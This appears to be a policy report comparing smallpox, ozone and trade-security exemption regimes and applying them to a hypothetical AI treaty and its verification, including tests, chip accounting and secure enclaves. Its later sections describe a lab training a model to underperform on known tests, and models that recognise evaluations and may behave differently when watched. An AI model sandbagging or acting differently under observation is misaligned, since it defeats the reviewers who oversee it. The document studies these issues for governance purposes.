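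Governments have sometimes been more cautious than the committee. In 2004 it recommended letting the two laboratories add a glowing marker to the smallpox virus, to speed up drug screening, and letting researchers put some of the virus's genes into related viruses. According to WHO's *Destruction des stocks de virus variolique* (2005), the director-general sent the second proposal back because of its possible effects on biological safety. Many governments were uneasy about the first proposal too. In 2007 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, banned genetic engineering of the virus (Lim, *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research*, 2007).

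### Why does the virus still exist?

WHO's advisers recommended destroying the remaining smallpox virus in 1986. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), an expert committee first proposed a deadline of 31 December 1993, but scientists objected that the virus was still useful for research. The committee then proposed 30 June 1995, and WHO's executive board postponed the question. In 1996 the World Health Assembly chose 30 June 1999, but said it would have to decide again before anyone destroyed the virus.

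In early 1998 WHO asked its 191 members whether the remaining stocks of smallpox virus should be destroyed. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destruction and one opposed it. The World Health Assembly nevertheless allowed the laboratories holding the virus to keep it until the end of 2002 at the latest. As that deadline approached, the Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" and set no new date. VOA reported that officials cited the fear of bioterrorism.

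The American case rests partly on the smallpox virus that others may be hiding. At the 2005 Assembly, the United States raised the possibility of undeclared stocks and called a deadline "arbitrary", according to *No WHA Endorsement of Genetically Engineered Smallpox virus* (Hammond and Lim, 2005). *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (Talk With Rattan, 2025) describes a US intelligence assessment that Russia probably keeps some of the virus for military use. Other governments cannot check that assessment. But forgotten stocks have been found. In 2014, workers discovered old vials at an American facility outside the CDC, and six of them contained live virus.

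Even a hidden Russian stock would not by itself prove that the United States needed one. Doctors would fight an outbreak with vaccines and drugs, so the live virus is useful only if scientists need it to develop better ones. In 2011 about 20 countries, including Iran, Malaysia, Thailand and Zimbabwe, opposed any further delay in destroying the virus. A Malaysian diplomat quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, saw no remaining scientific justification for keeping it. Others feared a laboratory accident, which could spread the disease to countries that had no part in the research.

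The opponents were also at a procedural disadvantage, because destroying the virus required a new agreement each time and the two holders only had to block it. In 2011 the Assembly again declared that the stocks should be destroyed but failed to agree on a date.

By 2024 the Assembly had changed its position and endorsed keeping the smallpox virus. It planned its next review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The main new argument was that research on the virus helps against mpox, a related disease that was spreading in Africa. Outsiders can test that argument, and the results are mixed. Smallpox vaccines protect against mpox, but trials found that the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not heal patients' sores any faster.

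### What could WHO do if a holder ignored it?

WHO could do very little on its own. Its rules for the virus rest on Assembly resolutions, which are not binding in the way a treaty is, and it cannot fine a government or seize samples. It can publish its inspectors' findings or report that a laboratory has refused them entry, which would make other countries suspect a weapons programme.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after emigrating that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon despite such suspicion, while hosting one of the two official collections.

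The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Although it could then have turned the inspectors away, a WHO team inspected the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May and found nothing that needed immediate correction, WHO (2026) reports. The United States has a selfish reason to cooperate because WHO also inspects the Russian laboratory, most recently in November 2025. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, had warned that the United States would lose its view of the Russian collection if it left WHO. One inspection does not show that the United States would still accept a refusal like the one Jahrling received.

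### How do ozone exemptions work?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has joined, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After set dates, members may not produce or import these chemicals unless the treaty or the other members allow an exception.

A company that wants an essential-use exemption has to go through its government, which nominates the use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts with specialist committees, tests the nomination against criteria that the members adopted in 1992:

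- The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
- There must be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.
- The users must take all economically feasible steps to limit the use and any emissions.
- Existing or recycled stocks must be insufficient.

The panel only advises. The members decide together, usually by consensus, and allow a fixed quantity for a limited time.

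Asthma inhalers that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a propellant were the best-known essential use. Patients needed them, but companies developed inhalers with other propellants, and the exemptions ended in the mid-2010s. Russia also obtained exemptions for a CFC that its space industry used as a solvent. The members allowed 100 tonnes in 2012 and 75 tonnes in 2015, and then Russia stopped asking. Russia's space programme has strategic value, but outside engineers could judge whether another solvent would work.

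### What happened to the American requests for methyl bromide?

American strawberry and tomato growers relied on methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for critical uses. To get an exception, a government must show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, that growers have no feasible alternative, and that somebody is making an appropriate effort to develop one. Quantities below are in tonnes, and the last column compares the amount granted with American consumption in 1991.

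| Year of use | Requested | Granted | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2012 | 1,182 | 1,023 | 4% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 1% |

Members failed to agree on the first request in November 2003 and had to hold a special meeting the following March. The exception they granted was generous, since the treaty had limited the United States to 30 percent of its 1991 level in the two years before the ban began.

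In the years shown, the members never cut a request by more than about 17 percent. The requests fell by 98 percent, and the United States made none for use after 2016. Growers had switched to other fumigants and methods, partly because they knew each exemption would expire. The review therefore seems to have worked more by making the government justify its requests again every year than by refusing them, although that effect is hard to separate from the progress of the substitutes.

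The same treaty lets members use methyl bromide without asking anyone when they treat traded goods for quarantine pests. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, while critical uses fell from about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to under 100 by the early 2020s. Part of the difference is technical, because some importing countries require treatment with methyl bromide and a quarantine treatment has to kill almost every pest. But users who never have to reapply also have less reason to look for a substitute.

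### Could a government defy the members?

A government could produce more than the members allowed, but it would have trouble hiding the excess and might lose trading rights under the treaty. Factories and shipments leave records, and scientists can measure many of the banned chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising although production had supposedly ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

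The members' decisions have limited legal force in the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the government, saying it had broken the members' conditions by allowing new methyl bromide while companies still held large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce those conditions. Congress had approved the treaty but not every later decision under it, and the judges saw serious constitutional problems in letting an international body make American law. If an international reviewer refused the cyber command's model, nobody could count on an American court to enforce the refusal. Congress might be able to require the second approval by statute, but somebody would probably challenge that law on the same constitutional grounds.

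### Why could armies keep using halon?

Halons are gases that put out fires quickly, at concentrations people can briefly breathe. Armed forces valued them in aircraft engines and in tanks, where a fuel fire can kill the crew within seconds. Halons also badly damage the ozone layer, so rich countries stopped producing them at the end of 1993 under the Montreal Protocol. That year the treaty's members refused every request to keep making them, partly because enough halon already existed.

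The treaty restricts production and trade, but not the use of chemicals a country already has. The Pentagon therefore built up a reserve in Richmond, Virginia, to supply its tanks and aircraft, partly by collecting halon from equipment it no longer needed. It did not have to prove to other countries that a tank needed halon. The European Union is stricter than the treaty, allowing halon only for listed uses, including several military ones, with end dates as late as 2040.

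Armed forces have reduced their dependence on halon where they could. Some newer American warships use water mist instead, and some newer aircraft use other gases. The remaining military uses persist more because halon is hard to replace in old equipment than because of any secret threat. The stock also shrinks whenever halon is used on a fire or leaks from a cylinder, so the exception has a physical limit even without a deadline.

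### How do the two regimes compare?

| | Smallpox research | Ozone exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | Researchers working through the two authorised laboratories | A government, on behalf of the users |
| What must they show? | A public health need that requires live virus | A necessary use, no feasible alternative, low emissions and insufficient stocks |
| Who decides? | WHO's secretariat, after expert review; the Assembly decides whether to keep the virus | The treaty's members, after expert review |
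| How long does permission last? | Projects have time limits; the stocks remain until the Assembly agrees to destroy them | Usually a year or two, then it lapses |
| Could the holder defy a refusal? | Yes, at the risk of suspicion and of losing sight of the other holder's laboratory | Yes, but others might detect it and restrict trade |

The rule on how long an exception lasts matters most. An ozone exemption ends if the members cannot agree, but deadlock in the Assembly leaves the smallpox stocks in place. The same governments might well have destroyed the virus in 1999 if the 1996 resolution had not required a further decision.

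### Would exceptions for AI shrink too?

Some exemptions would probably be needed only for a short time. Suppose a treaty banned the most capable hacking models, and a country's cyber command asked for a one-year exemption to find flaws in military software. A review panel could test whether a model already on the market found the same flaws. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by about half a year, the command would soon have a substitute for any particular model, and the panel could let the exemption lapse.

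This works much less well for attack. A fumigant still kills the pests in a strawberry field if a foreign farmer buys a better one, but the value of a hacking model depends on what rivals have. The command would want the newest model each year, and last year's would not be an adequate substitute. It could also argue that China secretly had a stronger model. A similar American argument about undeclared smallpox has helped keep the virus in existence for decades.

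The reviewed exceptions shrank most where outside experts could test a substitute, and the holders of smallpox virus kept their stocks by pointing to a threat that others could not assess. Two regimes are not much evidence, however, and the pattern isn't perfect. Smallpox research also brought benefits against mpox, and military use of halon lasted mainly because engineers had trouble replacing it.

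An expiry date would also be less effective for AI. A grower whose exemption ends cannot buy more methyl bromide, but the command would still have the model weights. A treaty could require the command to delete them in front of witnesses, as WHO staff watched South Africa destroy its fragments of smallpox DNA in 2014, but the witnesses could not rule out another copy.

The treaty would have to cover models that already existed. Otherwise the command could keep using them, as the Pentagon used its stock of halon, and unlike halon, the models would never run out. The panel would also have to work faster than the ozone experts did, since governments submitted their first methyl bromide requests about two years before the growing season.

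## Who judges whether a national security claim is genuine?

There is no judge that every major power accepts. Trade tribunals say they may check parts of a national security claim, while the United States says each government judges its own claims. A two-key rule would face the same disagreement, because almost any government that signed one would want an exception for national security.

A self-judging clause is a treaty exception that a state claims it alone may interpret. If the state is right, the exception can excuse anything. After a refusal, the government in the running example could declare the cyber command's model essential to its security, and the reviewer could not dispute the claim. The US president's power to refuse chemical weapons inspections is a self-judging clause in domestic law. Letting judges decide creates different problems, because they may ask to see secrets, and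 a government that loses may ignore their ruling.

### The wording of the trade exception

The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It lets a country withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets a country depart from the trade rules by taking any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

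The words "which it considers" clearly let the government judge some matters for itself, but which ones is not obvious. They might let it judge only whether the action is necessary, or also what the country's essential interests are, or even whether there is an emergency.

### How did Russia win without explaining itself?

In 2016 Ukraine complained to the WTO about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Trucks and trains had to detour through Belarus, and Russia banned some goods from crossing at all. Russia replied that it had acted in an emergency and that the WTO had no power to examine the matter further. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a WTO panel could not rule on such a claim.

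The three panellists disagreed with both governments. Their April 2019 decision was the first WTO ruling to discuss Article XXI, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. They reasoned in their report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), that a tribunal can determine the limits of its own jurisdiction and that the WTO's dispute rules make no special provision for security.

The panel decided that it should check for itself whether there was a war or emergency and whether the country acted during it, because the three descriptions in Article XXI would not limit governments if each government could decide whether it met them. An emergency could be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes were not enough by themselves.

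The panel found support in American records from 1947. The US delegation that helped draft the exception had debated whether each country should interpret it alone, and voted against the idea. An American delegate then told the other countries that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun".

The panel let the government decide what its essential security interests are and whether the action is necessary to protect them, but required it to act in good faith. A government may not relabel a commercial interest as a security interest, and it must describe the security interest well enough to show that it is real. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the government has to explain. The action must also be a plausible way to protect that interest, but the panel will not ask whether a milder action would have worked.

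Russia explained very little. It asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country that had lost control of its border, then pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel relied on public evidence for the rest, including UN resolutions and other countries' sanctions. It called Russia's description of its interests "minimally satisfactory" and ruled in Russia's favour, without considering who had caused the emergency.

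The case shows that a tribunal can review a security claim without classified evidence, but also that the test is easy to pass. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, finds obvious commercial motives for the restrictions. Some of the restrictions were an immediate response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel acknowledged this but thought the agreement was closely connected to the wider conflict. A government with both a security motive and a commercial one will usually pass the test.

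A government can still fail this test. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep a Qatari sports broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it saw no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's match coverage.

### Steel tariffs and the American reply

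In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, arguing that excessive imports threatened industries it needed for national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that the panel rejected the American argument that an oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. The panellists thought an emergency had to be comparable to war in its effect on relations between countries.

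The office of the US Trade Representative responded the same day, 9 December 2022, that national security issues "cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" and that this had been the American position for over 70 years (USTR, 2022). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the delegation's vote in 1947. The United States also said it did not intend to remove the tariffs in response to the rulings, according to Steel Market Update's *Final Thoughts* (2022).

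The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. The law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that the appeal put the rulings on hold indefinitely, so the United States did not have to change anything.

In March 2026, the United States asked the other WTO members, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), to adopt its position as the official interpretation of Article XXI. Each country would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether there was an emergency. A panel would only "note the invocation", according to the text quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The United States argues that cases against security measures are futile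 because no government will give up a measure it considers essential to its security on the advice of a trade panel. The steel case supports this argument only because the United States made sure the ruling had no effect.

One official told Third World Network anonymously that the proposal was "a seemingly dangerous change". The WTO's General Council ended its October meeting without a decision on reform, according to Law360. On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the Appellate Body's vacancies be filled, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some members have set up their own arrangement for appeals, but the United States has not joined it. Panels can therefore continue to apply the good-faith test, but the United States can still prevent rulings against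 it from taking effect.

### What has the International Court of Justice decided?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has been willing to review security claims, and how closely it does so depends on the treaty's wording. Nicaragua sued the United States over military attacks and a trade embargo. A 1956 treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The court pointed out that this treaty lacked GATT's words "it considers", and judged for itself whether the embargo was necessary.

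The United States imposed the embargo in May 1985, after criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years. The judges had no evidence that those policies had become a threat to American security at that point. In 1986 they ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the attacks and the embargo had broken the treaty, according to the ICJ summary. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

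The International Court of Justice considered a more generous exception in *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (*Djibouti v. France*, 2008). Djibouti asked for the French investigation file on Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died there in 1995. A treaty on criminal cases let either country refuse such a request if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. France refused, and later explained that the file contained intelligence documents. Djibouti also relied on a separate treaty of friendship, but the court held that this treaty could not prevent France from using the exception.

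The judges accepted France's reasons and did not order it to hand over even an edited file, but they found that France had broken its duty to give reasons when it refused. Citing the exception alone would not have been enough, and "some brief further explanation was called for", according to the judgment as quoted by International Law Observer. An explanation lets the refusing state show good faith and may help the other state change its request. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, one of the judges agreed that the court could examine France's reasons but called this power "very limited".

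An AI treaty could copy the duty to give reasons with little loss of secrecy. Officials would then have to explain more than they did in the June export directive, which Anthropic says did not describe the security concern.

### Could the government pay instead?

A treaty could let a government keep a measure it considers essential but require it to compensate the countries the measure harms. This idea also appears in the GATT records from 1947, where the American delegate said that nobody could call a proper security measure a violation, but that a country harmed by it should still be able to seek redress.

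Trade lawyers call this a non-violation complaint. The injured country argues that a measure, even if legal, has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect from the agreement. If it wins, the other country may keep the measure but should offer something in return, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two countries cannot agree, the injured country may seek permission to withdraw trade benefits it gives the other country. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed this kind of "rebalancing" as the remedy for security measures. It is unclear whether the Trump administration agrees.

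If countries can respond to a security measure by withdrawing trade concessions, nobody has to decide whether the security claim is genuine. But small countries may have little to withdraw. In 1986, a GATT panel considering the US embargo on Nicaragua concluded that permission to retaliate would achieve nothing, because trade between the two countries had already stopped. Countries that retaliate without permission also take a legal risk. China answered the American steel tariffs with its own tariffs, and in 2023 a WTO panel ruled against China. The USTR welcomed the decision (USTR, 2023).

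Responding in kind would be dangerous under an AI treaty if it let a rival train a forbidden model too, so requiring payment would be safer. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion loss, nine-tenths of it abroad, meant an expected loss of $18 billion to other countries and $2 billion at home. If the government had to pay other countries the $18 billion in advance, it would go ahead only if the model was worth more than the full $20 billion, which is the same threshold the reviewer would use.

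However, somebody would have to determine that the risk was 1 percent, and the government and the reviewer may well disagree about that figure. Waiting until after a disaster would avoid the need for an estimate, but the bill would be $1.8 trillion. Few governments could pay that, and any government would be tempted to dispute it.

### Leaving the treaty

A government that cannot use any of a treaty's exceptions may still be able to withdraw from the treaty. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The clause is self-judging because the member makes this decision itself, but it must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

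North Korea is the only country to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that only one day of the old notice remained. Many other members do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should at least say that a government that suspends its notice must begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

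Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how such an agreement should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he compared set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with a country leaving early. He assumes an agreement between NATO members and China that limits the computing power used to train a model, and recommends that it last five years while a new organisation works out when the limits could safely be relaxed. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

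Any member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave before the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. He adds that a different notice period might make sense if construction times changed, or if members could reliably track who was building data centres.

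This reasoning gives members less protection against one another than against an outsider. A government that already had the data centres could start training as soon as its notice expired, so a refusal might delay the cyber command by only four months. The stricter exit terms in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be safer, but a powerful government is less likely to accept them. A treaty could also state that a refusal is not itself an extraordinary event. The government would then have to cite a different event, though under a clause like Article X it would still judge whether that event qualified.

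### What could a tribunal check in the cyber command's case?

If an AI treaty let a government override a refusal during a war or emergency, a tribunal applying the test from the Russian case could learn a lot without seeing a target list or the model's classified results.

| Question | Evidence available | What would count against the government |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an emergency? | UN resolutions, sanctions, troop movements, attacks that several governments have publicly blamed on the adversary | Ordinary rivalry or a trade dispute |
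| Did the government act because of it? | Dates of the contract, the chip orders and the application | The laboratory had planned the same model as a commercial product a year earlier |
| What interest is at stake? | A short statement, such as a need to disrupt an enemy's military communications | The government cites the exception and says nothing more |
| Does the model plausibly serve that interest? | The contract, the list of authorised users and the location of the weights | Civilian customers will get the same model |

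These checks would work best against a laboratory that relabelled a commercial model as military after the reviewer had refused it. They would be much less useful against the cyber command, which really wants to break into an adversary's networks. If there was an emergency, the command's claim would probably pass. The tribunal could not ask whether a weaker, approved model would be good enough, because the government judges necessity. It also could not tell whether an adversary really had a stronger model.

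More importantly, a sincere government can still have a dangerous model. The good-faith test was designed to catch countries that use security as an excuse to protect their industries. It doesn't assess how likely thieves are to steal the weights or whether the model will obey orders. The exception should therefore work like an exemption for classified uses, covering how the command uses the model but not how it stores the weights, even in wartime.

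Negotiators should also be careful about copying Article XXI in full. Its exception for military supplies does not require an emergency, so a laboratory selling a model to a cyber command could claim it in peacetime.

Finally, the tribunal would have to be quick. The WTO set up the panel in the Russian case in March 2017 and got its report two years later. The cyber command could have trained and replaced several models in that time, so the treaty would have to specify whether the command may use the model while the judges are deciding.

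## Can an outside reviewer test a secret model without learning its secrets?

An outside reviewer could learn some of what it needs. Inspectors could probably establish how capable the cyber command's model was, and roughly how much computing went into it, without seeing a target list or taking away the weights. It would be much harder to show that no other copies existed, or that the model would behave in an operation as it had in the test. Most of the technology for protecting both sides' secrets is not yet ready for use against a government determined to cheat.

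### What does each side want to know or hide?

| The reviewer wants to know | The government wants to hide | How an answer could reveal the secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Unpatched flaws and methods of attack | The log of a successful attack shows the flaw |
| Whether it stays within its limits | The kinds of operation it is for | The limits describe the planned operations |
| Who holds the weights | Secret units and sites | A list of sites tells thieves where to look |
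| What the computers were doing | Targets and intelligence records | The training data may include stolen documents |

A detailed cyber result is useful to an attacker. If the reviewer reported that the model had entered a practice power grid through one manufacturer's remote-access software, an adversary who read the report would know to attack that software abroad and repair it at home. Failures are informative too. If the model could not handle industrial controllers, the adversary could worry less about its own power stations.

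The reviewer also has to keep the test secret, because a laboratory that saw it in advance could train the model to do badly on those particular tasks and so appear harmless.

### How much does "pass" or "fail" give away?

One protection is to let very little information out of the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer could accept hidden test questions if the only output was "pass" or "fail". That result carries at most one bit of information. One terabyte of model weights contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the weights this way.

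A reviewer who can keep asking yes-or-no questions can learn much more than a single answer reveals. It could ask whether the model succeeds more than half the time, then, depending on the answer, whether it succeeds more than a quarter or three-quarters of the time, halving the range with each question. Seven such questions would give the success rate to within a percentage point. Even one answer can reveal a secret if the question is narrow enough, such as whether the model can break into a particular make of router. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of questions in advance, and each answer should cover a wide mix of tasks.

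The drawback is that the laboratory can't tell from a bare "fail" what to fix, and other governments can't tell how dangerous the model is. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which reviewers also receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which part of a declaration needs a closer look.

### Can inspectors account for the chips?

A government could account for its chips to try to show that it had not trained a secret model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes much the same procedure as Baker and colleagues do. The government declares its data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras to catch anyone moving them, and measure the chips' power use. They then add up the declared work to see how much computing it leaves unexplained.

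A reviewer can only estimate how much computing a training run used. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a developer that cheats could attribute unexplained computing to this repetition. By the figures in the draft superintelligence agreement, 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. Even a 5 percent error in that total would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the draft allows for an entire training run.

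Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access. The power measurements still need research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these mechanisms, assesses only whether they are technically feasible. It leaves out objections about sovereignty, which would probably be the main obstacle at a military site.

Chip accounting could reveal that the laboratory was training a second frontier model in a declared data centre. It would miss a hidden data centre and perhaps computers rented in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* identifies as a way around the rules. It would also miss most of what the command did with a finished model. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and smaller uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

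### What could they check inside a classified data centre?

Inspectors could check some useful things without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could therefore check the cables and conclude that the site was running models rather than training a new one. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

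The arrangement would not prevent smaller-scale retraining. At the same speed per chip, 128 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about nine days, which might be plenty to train an existing model on the command's past intrusions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors can later compare it with the declared work. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared sites. The cyber command would have a further objection, because the recorded traffic would include the addresses of the networks it was attacking.

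Inspectors would have to rely mainly on what people tell them to find out who holds the weights. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential interviews and programmes for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. But a classified project may have a small, carefully vetted staff who could go to prison for talking. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres next to sensitive military installations, because that makes monitoring harder.

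### Can a government prove how it trained a model?

In principle, a reviewer can do this by having random parts of the training checked on a secure computer. In a method called proof of learning, the laboratory regularly saves the model's weights during training and records the data used between saved copies. It gives the reviewer a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that the laboratory cannot change a copy later without being detected. The reviewer then picks a few intervals at random. For each one, the secure computer starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training with the recorded data and checks whether the result roughly matches the later copy. Only the result of the comparison leaves the computer.

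This works well against large-scale falsification. A reviewer who checked 30 intervals would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false interval if the laboratory had falsified a tenth of them, but only a 26 percent chance if it had falsified one in a hundred. Baker and colleagues also warn that a laboratory might construct records that pass the check even though the training never happened, and they list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

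A successful check would show where the model came from and how much computing it took. The secure computer could also search the training data for forbidden material, such as dangerous biological sequences. But the check would not show what the command did to the model afterwards.

Some designs would build the checks into the chips or attach a guard processor to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for a two-key system, in which a large training run could start only after every party had signed it cryptographically. A government would probably see this equipment as a foreign off switch for its military computers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about how hard it would be to develop hardware that rival states could rely on. Optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale,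 while pessimists think it is impossible.

### Can both the model and the test stay secret?

In a small pilot, outside evaluators tested a Google model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. They also ran a private set of questions with Singapore's AI safety institute.

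The test took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running inside it.
2. Each side checks the fingerprint against software it has already examined.
3. Google sends in the weights and the evaluators send in their questions, both encrypted. Code runs only if both sides approve it.
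4. The enclave releases the overall scores and then shuts down.

The two sides still have to trust the company that made the chip and the company that runs the computer not to work together against them. In this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud service. Singapore may accept that, but China would be relying on American chips in an American company's building, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology, and the UN board doubts that the protection would hold against every state.

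The pilot also used a small model that fit on one H100 chip and answered questions. A cyber test needs a much larger model and a whole practice network for it to attack.

### What if the reviewers come to the model?

Until the hardware improves, sending people would be simpler. Baker and colleagues suggest a room with two layers of security. The reviewer would provide and guard the computers so that it can trust the results. To limit what information gets out, the government would control the surrounding space, block signals and search people as they leave. The UN board makes a similar suggestion for neutral data centres that rival states would build and protect together.

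If all the review staff need the home state's security clearance, that state can pick people unlikely to embarrass it. Joint selection would be fairer and has a precedent, since governments may already reject individual IAEA inspectors. But inspectors would still remember what they see and could leak it. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with home, which would slow a leak but not prevent one.

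An AI could inspect the secret model and then have its memory wiped. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests a modest version of this idea by running small open models on two parties' private data inside secure hardware. One of its tests used 250 Wikipedia abstracts, so the approach is far from ready to inspect a military laboratory. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

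Companies already let outsiders read some confidential material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions. An international reviewer should not give a government a veto over its review. It could let officials remove details from its explanation, but they should not be able to change or withhold the "pass" or "fail" result.

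### What if the pass mark is classified?

An outside reviewer cannot tell what a national approval means if the threshold is secret. The NSA's benchmark for covered models is classified, so if the US government said that the command's model fell below the threshold, the reviewer would not know whether the model had failed to attack a power grid or had attacked one too slowly to meet the threshold.

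Some secrecy is justified because developers could train their models to beat a public test, and the choice of tasks might show adversaries which attacks worry the NSA. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that even research on verification could help people evade it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks for experts to examine and keeping others confidential.

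The two authorities could also compare their tests without exchanging questions. Each would test the same ten open-weight models and say which ones crossed its threshold. If four models crossed the NSA's threshold and seven crossed the reviewer's, everybody would know that the American standard was looser. This would work less well if no open-weight model crossed either threshold.

The tests must also be hard enough to distinguish between models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the limits of the AI Security Institute's test suite. When the best models complete nearly every test, their scores no longer show how far apart they are in ability.

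### What if the model knows it is a test?

Frontier models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

There is some evidence that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own behavioural audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, that activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A reviewer would need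 to know both to correct for the effect.

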